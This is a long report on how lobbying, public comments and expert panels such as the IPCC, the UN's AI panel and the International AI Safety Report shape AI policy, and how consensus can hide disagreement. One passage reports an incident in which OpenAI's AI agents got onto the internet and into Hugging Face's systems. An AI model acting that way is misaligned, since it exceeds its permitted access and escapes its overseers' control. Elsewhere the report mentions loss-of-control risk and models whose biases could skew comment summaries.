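The mayors' preference for large studies made sense when the studies were well designed, but it could mislead someone comparing surveys of AI experts, because a large sample does not make up for a low response rate.

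Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville studied policymakers at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and found that they moved their estimates further after good news about a programme than after bad news. The policymakers also paid too little attention to how uncertain a result was. Neglecting uncertainty would matter a great deal for AI risk, because experts' estimates vary widely.

### What agencies do with written comments

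Written comments are easier to trace than conversations. US agencies publish their proposed rules, the comments they receive and the final rules, and courts expect them to answer significant comments. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) reported on 42.3 million comments submitted since 2016 to 44 federal agencies or parts of agencies. They used language models to match comments with the agencies' replies and with changes between the proposed and final rules.

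Agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they answered, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%. Most of the rest received an acknowledgement or a reply that the models could not classify. Some comments also appear to have supplied the text of the law itself:

| | Provisions the agency modified | Provisions the agency added |
|---|---|---|
| Matched comments whose wording the agency adopted | 10.8% | 26% |
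| Matched comments whose substance the agency took up in its own words | 11.8% | 32% |

These shares cover only comments that the researchers matched to a modified or new provision, so a commenter's overall chance of changing a rule is much lower. Of the proposed provisions that the researchers could compare with a final rule, agencies kept about half unchanged, modified fewer than one in twelve, and dropped most of the rest. The models also made labeling errors. People checked 51 cases that the models had labeled as direct adoption and confirmed about 80% of them.

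A match doesn't prove that the comment caused the change. An agency might have planned the revision already, or heard the same phrase from a lobbyist in a meeting. Agencies adopted wording from 74% of the matched comments they said they agreed with and from 2.6% of those they rejected. This pattern would appear if comments persuaded officials, but also if officials agreed with whichever comments suited their plans.

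Spangher and colleagues see their data as supporting the theory of information capture. They found that 63% of industry comments were mainly about economic costs and benefits, and 67% of law firms' comments were mainly about legal authority. Agencies must address both kinds of argument, though they can still reject them. Individuals spread their comments across many concerns. Tran and colleagues, by contrast, found that companies cited less research than most other commenters on AI. Both findings can be true, because a company can make an economic argument without citing research.

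These rules cover subjects ranging from health care to wildlife, and the results may not apply to frontier AI. An agency that issues a binding rule has a legal reason to answer its critics, but a government that only asks for views on an AI strategy can leave the replies unanswered.

A newer risk is that an AI tool may process the comments before an official reads them. At least seven federal agencies report using AI tools to help analyse comments. When Spangher and colleagues asked language models to write comments, most models sided with labour unions less often than with any other group. They did not test how well models summarise other people's comments, but a tool with the same leaning could influence which views reach officials, and no witness list would reveal this.

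### Changes to AI laws

The available evidence on AI law itself consists of case studies that compare what someone lobbied for with the resulting text. These are weaker evidence than experiments because nobody can see how the same bill would have turned out without the lobbying.

One of the better documented cases is from California. In 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. In July, Anthropic sent legislators a list of changes it wanted. Amendments in August removed a proposed state body to oversee frontier models and most of the attorney general's power to sue a developer before any harm had occurred. Anthropic had asked for both changes, and Wiener said the amendments responded to concerns from the company and others in the industry.

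An acknowledgement from the bill's sponsor is much stronger evidence of influence than a resemblance between two texts. But other critics wanted some of the same changes, so it is still unclear how the bill would have read without Anthropic's letter. Influence over the wording also did not determine whether the bill became law. Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI and other companies opposed it, and Newsom vetoed it.

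After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy specialists for advice, which they gave in the California report on frontier AI policy. In September 2025 he signed a successor bill, SB 53. It requires the disclosure and whistleblower protection that the report supported, but does not require companies to hire outside auditors. The group can therefore claim some influence on the law, though less than the overlap suggests, because SB 1047 had already included whistleblower protection.

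The evidence from the European Union is weaker. In June 2023, *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had sent European officials a document the previous September, arguing that general-purpose AI systems should not automatically count as high-risk under the planned AI Act. The draft that the European Parliament approved that June did not put them in the high-risk category. But Google and Microsoft had argued for the same thing, and lawmakers may have had their own reasons. The final Act also placed separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, so the companies were still regulated despite their success on one clause.

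Tracing influence through changes to a text only works if the text exists. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 study of regulatory capture in the United States, where industry succeeds in bending regulation toward its own interests. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, and 13 named advocacy. If companies persuade legislators that a subject isn't worth a bill, there will be no draft to compare. The interviews are now mainly of historical interest, and they record what experts suspected companies had achieved, which may differ from what they did achieve. But they suggest that the well-documented cases may not be the ones where industry had the most influence.

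### From a meeting to a decision

Experiments have shown that a signal of money can improve access to senior people in Congress, and that hearing about research can change a mayor's policy. No experiment cited here followed the same officials from the invitation to the decision. A rough calculation suggests why that would be difficult.

Suppose describing people as donors raises their chance of meeting senior staff by 13 percentage points, as in Congress, and hearing their case raises the chance of action by 10 points, as in Brazil. Describing people as donors would then change the decision in about 1.3% of offices. Just under 5% of the offices in Kalla and Broockman's experiment cosponsored the bill. Researchers would need more than 4,000 offices in each group to reliably detect a rise of 1.3 points from that base, and the House has only 435 members.

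The two effects come from different countries and very different decisions, so the 1.3% is only an illustration. Still, it shows why seeing no effect on cosponsorship is poor evidence that access is harmless, and why lobbying can be worthwhile even if most meetings achieve nothing. A company that can afford hundreds of meetings needs only a few to succeed, while a research group that gets only two will probably see no result.

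There is some evidence, mainly from California, that access affects the wording of frontier AI laws, but almost none that it affects what legislators believe about the risks. Even proof that access changed a law's wording would not show whether the official ended up better or worse informed. For example, a developer who persuades a legislator to drop an unworkable test has influenced the law and may also have improved it.

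## How do official scientific bodies choose their experts?

A government can choose whose advice to seek instead of waiting for people to ask for meetings. It can set up a scientific panel, publish the qualifications for membership, and ask the members for a joint account of the evidence, which should make lobbying budgets matter less. But somebody still picks the members, and a panel of 40 can be as unrepresentative of experts as the people who get meetings with a minister.

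Panels differ mainly in who nominates members, who appoints them, what kind of balance the group must have, and what members must declare about their interests. Several bodies that now advise on AI borrowed parts of their rules from older bodies.

### Climate scientists and American committees

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the usual comparison for an international AI panel, as the United Nations University (2025) notes. Governments and observer organisations nominate scientists as authors, and a bureau of scientists elected by the governments chooses among the nominees. The bureau must aim for a range of scientific views and regions, a balance of men and women, and a mix of veterans and newcomers.

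Judging by the IPCC's own figures, such aims can change who takes part. The IPCC chose 664 authors from 3,771 nominees for its current round of reports. Women make up 46% of them, up from 33% in the previous round, and the share from developing countries and economies in transition rose from 44% to 51%. It's harder to tell whether the authors also cover the range of scientific views, because the IPCC does not count authors by opinion.

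Letting governments nominate authors can raise doubts about conflicts of interest. Environmental Health News' *Saudi oil official's role in climate science report* summarises a Politico report about Mustafa Babiker, an economist who had worked for the oil company Saudi Aramco for 18 years. He was put forward to help lead a chapter on cutting fossil fuel emissions, and scientists and watchdog groups warned that this could damage the IPCC's credibility. An oil economist may know a lot about what cutting emissions would involve, but outsiders can't easily judge whether his interests affect the chapter, because the IPCC keeps authors' declarations of interests confidential and has a standing committee review them. The IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy until 2011, 23 years after its founding.

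American law, by contrast, explicitly requires a balance of opinion. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, a federal advisory committee's membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the committee's functions. The Act does not define fair balance, and courts have struggled to enforce the requirement. In 1989 a consumer group lost a challenge to the membership of a food-safety committee that had no consumer advocates. One appeal judge thought the committee was balanced enough, a second thought courts had no standard for deciding, and the third dissented.

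Agencies have also bypassed the conflict-of-interest checks. In 2004 Congress's audit office reported that some departments appointed scientists to technical committees as "representatives" of a viewpoint. Representatives are legally expected to have a stake in the outcome, so these scientists did not go through the checks that apply to independent experts, even though the committees wanted them for their expertise.

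The US National Academies, private bodies that advise the federal government on science, follow stricter rules. They must publish the names of proposed committee members for public comment before a study begins. No one with a relevant conflict of interest may serve unless the Academies judge that person indispensable and disclose the conflict. People with strong opinions may serve as long as other members balance them. However, Krimsky and Schwab (2017) found that six of the 20 members of the Academies' committee on genetically engineered crops had relevant financial interests that the committee's report did not disclose.

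### How the UN filled 40 seats

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers a broader subject than the climate panel and has much less time to assess it. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), it is to summarise research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI every year. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity.

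Candidates applied through an open call between 25 September and 31 October 2025. According to the UN's FAQ on the panel, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, or about 65 for each seat. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that three UN bodies reviewed the candidates. They were the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the education and science agency UNESCO, and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which handles technology policy for the Secretary-General.

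Secretary-General António Guterres then drew up a list of 40 people for the General Assembly to appoint. Under the resolution, he had to look for outstanding expertise, an interdisciplinary perspective, and geographical and gender balance, and give "due consideration" to governments' nominees. At most two members could share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees could not serve. The UN has not said how much weight each criterion carried, so an unsuccessful applicant can't tell whether someone else was better qualified or came from a less represented country.

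The General Assembly had passed the resolution by consensus, but in February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to two, with two abstentions, while 72 of its 193 members did not vote. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against them. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, the American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

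Ukraine abstained because it objected to Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated, citing his links to Russian institutions and to a large state-owned bank. His UN biography confirms that he is a managing director at Sberbank and chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission. Because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could not oppose his appointment without also withholding support from the other 39 candidates. Voting on the whole list gives the panel political backing but does little to check individual members.

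The rules for the UN's AI panel were a compromise. Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, describes the negotiations in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in June 2026. The bloc wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts and some role in guiding the panel, while richer countries resisted anything that might give governments influence over it. All sides agreed to keep the technology companies at a distance, but they could not agree on detailed working rules, so the resolution contains hardly any. In the IPCC, a plenary of governments decides the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval. The UN panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs had to write their own while also producing a first report within months.

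### Who the 40 are

The biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members* show that the balance rules worked as intended. The panel has 19 women and 21 men, of 37 nationalities. Only China, Germany and the United States have two members each. At least ten members are nationals of Asian countries, while Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study of AI risk specialists had 17 participants in Asia despite being nearly seven times as large.

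But nationality is only a rough guide to where a scientist works. Two members are American, but seven have their main job in the United States, including a Senegalese and a Latvian who both teach at Princeton. Half of the eight African members hold academic posts in Europe or North America. These scientists may well know their home countries' problems better than the other members do, but they have spent much of their careers among the same universities, funders and conferences as those members.

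Other conditions of membership probably have the same effect. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* asked for applications in English. Members receive no pay, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* warns that scientists in poorer countries may find it hard to take part if their jobs are already short of resources. A professor at a rich university, or a company researcher whose employer supports the work, can more easily give up the time.

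Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies (Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce), and doubts whether the panel can stay free of the industry's influence. The four make up 10% of the panel, a smaller share than business had among congressional witnesses. Several other members run or helped to found smaller technology firms. No member works for OpenAI or Anthropic, so the panel can learn what those companies have seen in their unreleased models only by asking them or reading what they publish.

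Most members study subjects other than catastrophic risk, such as children's rights, computational linguistics, health, data visualisation and particle physics. Only two of the 40 short biographies mention work on AI safety or alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). Yoshua Bengio, one of the two co-chairs, has also done such work recently, but his biography doesn't mention it. This mix of fields suits a report on everything from farming to disinformation, but on loss of control, a few members will know the literature in detail and the rest will depend on them.

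### Donors, secretariat and declarations

The most detailed criticism of the panel's independence came in July 2026, when the panel published its first report. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) found that the report named its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology sector. The report did not give the amounts, the conditions or the split between money and in-kind support, and it included no declarations of members' interests.

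Funding was a concern from the start. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) warned that the secretariat would apparently depend on voluntary funding, including from technology firms. The resolution invited companies to contribute, provided that the contributions were public. In the *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, a journalist asked Guterres how an organisation with no money would pay for the panel, and he replied that there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding". None of the four donors named in July is an AI company, which partly addresses the concern. But a panel that has to raise money every year may still hesitate to annoy potential donors.

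Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence of capture. They ask the panel to publish each member's interests, set up a standing conflict-of-interest committee, and require members to step aside from topics where they have a conflict. They also want donors to pay into a common pool, so that no single government funds a particular piece of work. Other scientific bodies go further than the UN panel had by July. The European Medicines Agency, for example, keeps a searchable database of its experts' declared interests.

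The secretariat's placement is a separate problem. According to Oweke, governments did not want to put it in the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and the resolution called on a wider group of UN agencies instead. Guterres's envoy Amandeep Gill, who leads that office, ended up coordinating it anyway, with staff from the ITU and UNESCO. The office, the ITU and UNESCO also reviewed the candidates. Tucker and colleagues want a firewall between the secretariat and the scientific work because the office has its own policy aims. The UN says in its FAQ that the secretariat provides support only when the panel requests it, does not direct the science, and cannot review or approve the findings.

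In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), an investigation for the British newspaper Byline Times, reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the newspaper, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after the investigation.

The UN's general position is that members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, both when they apply and throughout their term. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) is a critical essay on overlapping advisory roles, but it presents the UN's handling of conflicts as a good example. It reports that officials assessed declarations before nomination and agreed on remedies where needed, including having members step aside.

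Both accounts can be right, because officials who look for conflicts and manage them will also have some to acknowledge. Outsiders can't judge whether officials managed these conflicts well without seeing the declarations. It is also unclear which way a tie to a donor would push a member. A donor who financed an AI company may want it to prosper, may have given the money out of concern about safety, or both. A minister can't correct for an interest without knowing its direction, which can't be determined from a statement that only says a member has a link to a donor.

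### Whose research sets the agenda?

A panel can have a well-balanced membership and still concentrate on the interests of a few members. Tucker and colleagues complain that the July report emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk and covers the harms of existing systems more thinly. They say this emphasis matches the research agendas of some of the panel's most prominent members, though they don't question those members' integrity. They object that the panel never explained how it ranked its topics, so readers cannot tell whether a subject is prominent because of its importance or because of who sat on the panel.

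The dispute sharpened in September, when the panel issued its first thematic brief, a shorter paper that it can produce between annual reports. The brief covered an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents got onto the internet and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, ask why the panel chose this case and treated it mainly as a failure of alignment. They see it as an ordinary failure of security and corporate oversight. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, makes a similar complaint about the July report, whose definition of AI omits the people who develop and train it.

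The choice of topic may have an innocent explanation, since the incident was recent and much discussed, and governments wanted to understand it. The brief also covered legal liability and said that no reliable estimate exists of how likely human extinction or marginalisation is. The critics have research agendas too. Virginia Dignum leads a laboratory on responsible AI and served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. The website that published all three articles has received grants from the Omidyar Network.

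Still, the membership list makes the complaint harder to dismiss. Only about three of the 40 members are specialists in AI safety, so a report whose emphasis reflected the average member would not have put catastrophic risk in the foreground. The other members may have read the evidence and agreed that the risk deserved the space, or the co-chairs and the few specialists may have had more influence over the outline than their numbers suggest. Minutes showing who proposed each topic and which topics the panel rejected would help to distinguish these explanations. The British delegate had asked for something close to that in February, when he urged members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish the procedures.

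### When one person chooses the team

The *International AI Safety Report* gives a prominent scientist influence by design. Britain commissioned it after hosting a summit on AI safety in November 2023, and appointed Bengio to chair it. According to Kahl, the chair had authority over the report's scope and over the choice of writers and senior advisers. Governments nominate members of a panel that advises the chair on the report's development. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* describes a panel with nominees from 30 countries, the EU, the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and the UN.

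This arrangement is quick. The interim version came out six months after the summit, whereas a full IPCC cycle takes six or seven years. A chair who picks the writers can choose people who know the latest work and finish on time, without bargaining over seats with 30 governments. But a chair tends to know, and rate highly, people who work on similar problems. Government nominees can object to a draft, but they are responding to someone else's outline.

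The British government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out principles and procedures under which the process should be open and publicly known, subject to confidentiality and security. Kahl found that the public record did not extend to conflicts of interest. In April 2025 the government announced a £720,000 contract, awarded without competition, for Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. It explained that the report needed writers and researchers who answered to its chair, and that Mila could employ them. Officials prepared the conflict-of-interest assessment that the law requires. When a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would publish even a summary, the minister replied only that the law required the government to confirm the assessment, and that it had done so.

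Kahl also notes that Bengio belongs to the EU's scientific panel on AI, chairs the group that advises Canada's AI safety institute, and sits on the expert advisory board of the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute. The fund awarded up to £697,756 to a project that Bengio leads at LawZero, a non-profit he founded. The government says the board plays no part in choosing which projects to fund. It did not answer a question about what interests the board's members had declared. Kahl makes no allegation against Bengio and calls each role reasonable on its own. Kahl argues that each institution checks its own decision and none has shown that it considered the roles together.

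Overlapping membership also makes the number of reports a poor measure of how widely experts share a view. Suppose a UN report, the *International AI Safety Report* and a warning from the EU panel all stress loss of control, and the same scientist helped to shape all three. A minister who reads them learns less about expert agreement than if three independent bodies had reached the same view. The overlap doesn't make the warning wrong, and Bengio is one of many people who hold this view.

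### Keeping industry out, or bringing it in

The EU's panel has the strictest rule about companies. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) set up the panel to provide independent expertise for enforcing the AI Act. The European Commission chooses the members from applicants to a public call. Each member state, and each of the three other countries in the European Economic Area, should have one to three nationals on the panel if suitable candidates apply. The Commission also aims for gender balance.

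The European Commission's (2025) call for experts also requires candidates to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, both when they apply and throughout their term. The draft regulation ruled out "financial or other interests" in such companies. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties welcomed that principle in its *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel*, arguing that the panel should avoid even the appearance of a conflict of interest.

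The European rule would exclude at least the four employees of American technology companies from the UN panel, and probably some of the company founders. That would remove an obvious source of bias, but also people who know from experience how developers build and test models. The rule allows former company staff to serve if they have cut their ties, but their knowledge will soon be out of date. The European panel therefore depends on the Commission's legal powers to get information from developers that its members don't have.

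The US president directly appoints the members of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Of the 13 named in March 2026, one was a university researcher, while others included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The executive order that set up the council in January 2025 gave its purpose as bringing together the best minds from academia, industry and government to secure American leadership in science and technology. When it announced the members, the White House said they would focus on what new technologies mean for American workers.

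A council of chief executives is a sensible choice for learning what American companies can build and what stands in their way. Chief executives also know things about unreleased models that no professor does. The case for such a council is much weaker if the president wants to know how dangerous those models are, because most of the members would lose money from restrictions and almost none would lose standing with academic colleagues for playing down a risk. The order allows up to 24 members, so even if all 11 remaining seats went to university researchers, university researchers would hold only half of the seats.

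The legal requirement of fair balance does little to prevent this, because it applies to a committee's functions as well as its members' points of view. If the White House defines the council's function as technological leadership, it can argue that business leaders are the relevant experts.

The UN has an executive-led body too. Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, reported in July 2026 that the UN and the ITU were convening an AI for Good Global Commission, co-chaired by Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, and Rwanda's President Paul Kagame. Its members include the chief executive of Amazon and a co-founder of Anthropic. The commission was due to hold its first meeting in Geneva within days of the scientific panel presenting its report there. The commission is not a scientific body and does not need to be neutral, but a minister in Geneva that week could have heard from both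 bodies under the UN's name, and the commission's members were better known.

### Where each rule tends to lead

Nationality limits can distort a panel in the same way as equal seats for companies and universities. Suppose another field has 1,000 experts, with 200 in each of two large countries and ten in each of 60 smaller ones. Sixty percent of the experts in the large countries and 30% of those elsewhere hold view A, for a total of 420 people, or 42% of the field. A panel of 40 with at most two members per country has room for four people from the large countries and 36 from the rest. If the members are typical of their countries, about 13 of them, or 33%, will hold view A.

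The UN had good reasons to cap the number of panel members from any one country. Without the cap, American and Chinese scientists might have filled much of the panel, and countries that build no frontier models would have had little reason to trust it. But a government that wants to know the balance of opinion in the field still needs a survey.

Bias towards prominent people is harder to remove, because nearly every appointment procedure depends on signs of distinction that officials can recognise, such as prizes, citations and previous appointments. When Britain announced Bengio as chair of its report, it listed his membership of a UN advisory board among his credentials. Kahl connects this to the sociologist Robert Merton's "Matthew effect", in which recognition attracts more recognition. When several governments choose the same person, outsiders cannot tell whether each government independently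 judged that person the best choice or the later ones relied on the judgement of the earlier ones.

Prominent scientists are not, as a rule, more alarmed about AI than others. Yann LeCun is as famous as Yoshua Bengio and dismisses the extinction risk that Bengio warns about. A preference for fame could therefore tilt a panel either way, depending on which famous scientists a government chooses. But it consistently favours researchers in older subjects and established programmes over those whose work is too new to have won awards, which is a drawback in a field where some of the relevant systems are only a few months old.

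The leanings in the last column below are inferences from each body's rules and membership. Asking the members AI Impacts' survey questions would be an easy way to test these inferences.

| Body | Who proposes and who appoints | Required balance | Declared interests | Likely leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Governments and observer organisations nominate; an elected bureau of scientists selects | Scientific views, region, gender, experience | Confidential; a standing committee reviews them | Towards scientists whom governments are comfortable nominating |
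| US National Academies | The Academies propose and appoint, after public comment | Points of view | Conflicts bar a member unless unavoidable and disclosed | Towards established American academics |
| UN panel on AI | Open call; the Secretary-General lists 40; the General Assembly appoints | Region, gender, discipline; at most two per nationality or affiliation | Members disclose them to the UN; its July 2026 report published none | Towards scientists with international careers, and the co-chairs' subjects |
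| *International AI Safety Report* | Britain appointed the chair, who selects writers; governments nominate advisers | Many countries among the advisers | Britain assessed the Mila contract for conflicts but has not published the assessment | Towards the chair's research agenda and network |
| EU scientific panel | Open call; the European Commission selects | One to three nationals per country where possible; gender | No interests in AI providers; members file declarations | Towards academics without current inside knowledge |
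| US President's Council | The president chooses | "Fairly balanced" for its functions | Checks depend on whether members serve as experts or representatives | Towards company leaders and the president's priorities |

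## What happens to disagreement inside an expert panel?

An expert panel can include the full range of views in a field and still publish a report that leaves some of them out. Most panels work by consensus, revising a text until no member objects strongly enough to block it, so members may still disagree at the end. Suppose five experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. All five could truthfully sign the sentence "we cannot rule out a catastrophe", but a minister who reads it won't learn that the highest estimate is 500 times the lowest.

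### Where a view can drop out

A typical report goes through six stages: setting the scope, assigning authors, drafting, review, approval and summary. If a minority view had an 80% chance of surviving each stage, it would appear in the summary only 26% of the time, even if nobody set out to suppress it.

Some disagreements are missing from a panel's report because they fall outside its scope. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) leaves out autonomous weapons because the panel's founding resolution limits it to non-military AI. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping the bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harms that the 2025 edition covered. This was sensible because the UN panel was to cover the broader concerns. But some experts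 think present harms deserve more attention than frontier risks, and a report about frontier risks has no natural place for that objection.

Assigning authors to a chapter can remove a view by chance. If four members of a 40-person panel hold a view and five members are picked at random to write a chapter, there is a 57% chance that none of the four will be picked. A chair who picks authors by specialism may do better or worse than chance, depending on whether specialists in a subject tend to agree.

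The person who writes the first draft has an advantage, because everyone else has to argue for changes. Short deadlines make this worse. The UN panel wrote its July report within three months of its first meeting. It met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online, and left wider consultation with outside experts until after the report was written. Groups also tend to discuss what all their members already know. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study of US drug committees, attributes this partly to the effort of explaining specialist knowledge and partly to fear of looking foolish.

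Reviewers can restore a missing view only if the authors accept their comments. The 2026 safety report went to outside specialists, government nominees, senior advisers, companies and civil-society groups, and its authors used the feedback "where appropriate". The acknowledgements list many of the reviewers but not their objections. The IPCC publishes review comments with the authors' replies, so outsiders can check which objections the authors rejected.

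Disagreement that survives approval may still be lost in the summary or the publicity. In the United Nations (2026) press release for the July report, co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that science could not guarantee AI would not cause catastrophic harm, a statement all five experts in the example could accept. The other co-chair, Maria Ressa, said the risks were "too high", and Secretary-General António Guterres called the report's message clear. None of them mentioned disagreement within the panel.

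### Three reports on AI

The UN panel has a mandate to document scientific disagreement as well as consensus. Its July report claims a "broad consensus" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. This disclaimer reveals little about what the 40 members argued over, because it nearly repeats one in an earlier report, the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity*, which claimed a "majority consensus". Both reports describe the members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", where "unilateral" presumably means "unanimous".

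Tucker and colleagues' complaint that the panel presented a "smoothed" consensus despite its mandate is only partly fair. On economics, the panel reported forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a scenario in which output rises tenfold while wages fall sharply. It also noted that experts in one large survey disagreed mainly about how the economy would absorb AI, and much less about how fast AI would advance.

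The complaint is stronger on loss of control. The panel wrote that this risk grows significantly as AI systems gain more freedom to act, but it did not describe the views of experts who consider the risk remote. Its examples of subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions included productivity, jobs and biological misuse, but not loss of control, although researchers disagree widely about how likely AI is to end in catastrophe.

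The *International AI Safety Report* has clearer rules on disagreement, but they also let one person decide the final wording. Under the procedures that the UK government published for the first report in February 2024, that person is the chair, who also has authority over the scope and the choice of writers. The report must state where experts agree, and where and why they disagree. Government nominees on the advisory panel who still object to a near-final draft can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The procedures do not give writers or senior advisers this right.

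The 2026 edition describes the chair's role more softly. The writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the content under Bengio's leadership, while he kept ultimate responsibility. A disclaimer adds that the report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or any other individual. This is reasonable for a review of other people's research, but it means readers cannot tell who endorses a disputed sentence.

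The first full edition, from January 2025, described three camps on loss of control: experts who thought it implausible in the next several years, experts who thought it likely, and experts who gave it a modest chance but took it seriously because it would be so severe. The 2026 edition's summary gives shortages of data or energy as possible causes of slow progress, and AI speeding up AI research as a possible cause of fast progress. A minister can watch for any of these. But neither passage shows how many experts are in each camp, so a minister might assume that the camps are the same size.

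California's working group did the most to show what outsiders objected to. It published a draft in March 2025 and invited comments until 8 April, using the feedback form to ask on which topics people were finding it hard to reach scientific consensus. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the group received over 60 responses, with at least a quarter each from universities, industry and civil society. The final version, published in June, has a chapter summarising the criticisms of each section and listing what the authors changed.

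Some respondents thought it unfair to compare AI companies with tobacco and fossil fuel companies, because AI developers publish safety reports voluntarily. Others disagreed over legal thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model. Some called them necessary, while others wanted the authors to reject them more firmly. The authors strengthened their criticism of relying on computing power alone. They acknowledged that they still disagreed with many of the critiques but considered them worth public debate.

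The authors had promised not to publish individual responses or attribute comments to anyone. This may have encouraged candour, but it means readers cannot tell whether phrases such as "some comments" and "several comments" refer to three people or 20. The authors also left out most of the support they received, to save space, so readers cannot compare the number of critics and supporters. In the introduction, the authors write only one sentence about the likelihood of severe harm from AI, which is that experts disagree about it.

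### Scales for confidence and likelihood

The IPCC has spent decades developing a standard vocabulary for expert disagreement. Under a guidance note by Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), IPCC authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and agreement as low, medium or high. They combine the two into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. When they can quantify the uncertainty, they use a separate likelihood scale for the probability that something is true or will happen.

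| IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Separate scales for likelihood and confidence let a panel distinguish a well-understood small risk from one that nobody understands. A lottery win is exceptionally unlikely, and confidence in that is very high. A panel on AI might call loss of control unlikely but have low confidence in that judgement, so a minister would know not to rely on it much. "Low agreement" still doesn't show whether experts are split into two opposing camps or spread evenly across the range of views.

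Readers do not interpret terms such as "very likely" as the authors intend. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave volunteers sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities the words conveyed. The volunteers' answers were generally closer to 50% than the official ranges, so they underestimated the probability meant by "very likely" and overestimated the one meant by "very unlikely". Budescu and colleagues found the same pattern in 2014 across 24 countries and 17 languages. Printing the numerical range beside the term reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

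The likelihood scale's lowest categories are also too wide for AI risk. The median AI researcher's estimate of a 5% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment would count as "very unlikely", and so would an estimate of 9%. Officials also use that phrase for risks they can ignore. A panel would do better to print the number for an outcome this severe.

### Approval by governments

Government delegates must also approve an IPCC summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus, in a meeting with the scientists who wrote it. The scientists can refuse any wording that conflicts with the full report, but they can't force governments to accept a sentence. If the delegates can't reach consensus, the rules allow differing views to be explained and recorded.

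Approval makes it harder for a government to reject the findings later, since its own delegate accepted them. But it gives each government a chance to remove what it finds awkward. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead a chapter of the 2014 IPCC report, complained that delegates had cut nearly three-quarters of the summary's section on international cooperation because each passage made some government uncomfortable. That case may be unusual. Mach and colleagues (2016) found that the text of several IPCC summaries grew by 17% to 53% during government review and approval, and that outright failures to agree were rare.

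The AI reports do not go through this process. The UN panel had full discretion over what it wrote, and the advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report* gives only technical feedback. Governments' objections therefore can't explain why the UN panel wrote so little about disagreement over loss of control.

### Severe outcomes that consensus leaves out

Oppenheimer, O'Neill, Webster and Agrawala (2007) argued in *The Limits of Consensus* that a panel's search for agreement can hide unlikely but severe outcomes. Their main example was the IPCC's 2007 projection that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range excluded rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because scientists did not understand them well enough to agree on a number. The IPCC stated this exclusion, but a reader who remembered only the range would have missed the outcome that mattered most to a coastal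 city. Oppenheimer and colleagues wanted panels to give disputed extremes as much attention as points of agreement, including by asking experts for their individual judgements.

A consensus report can include possible outcomes outside its central range. In 2021 the IPCC gave a central range for sea level rise under very high emissions and added, with low confidence, that it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres by 2100.

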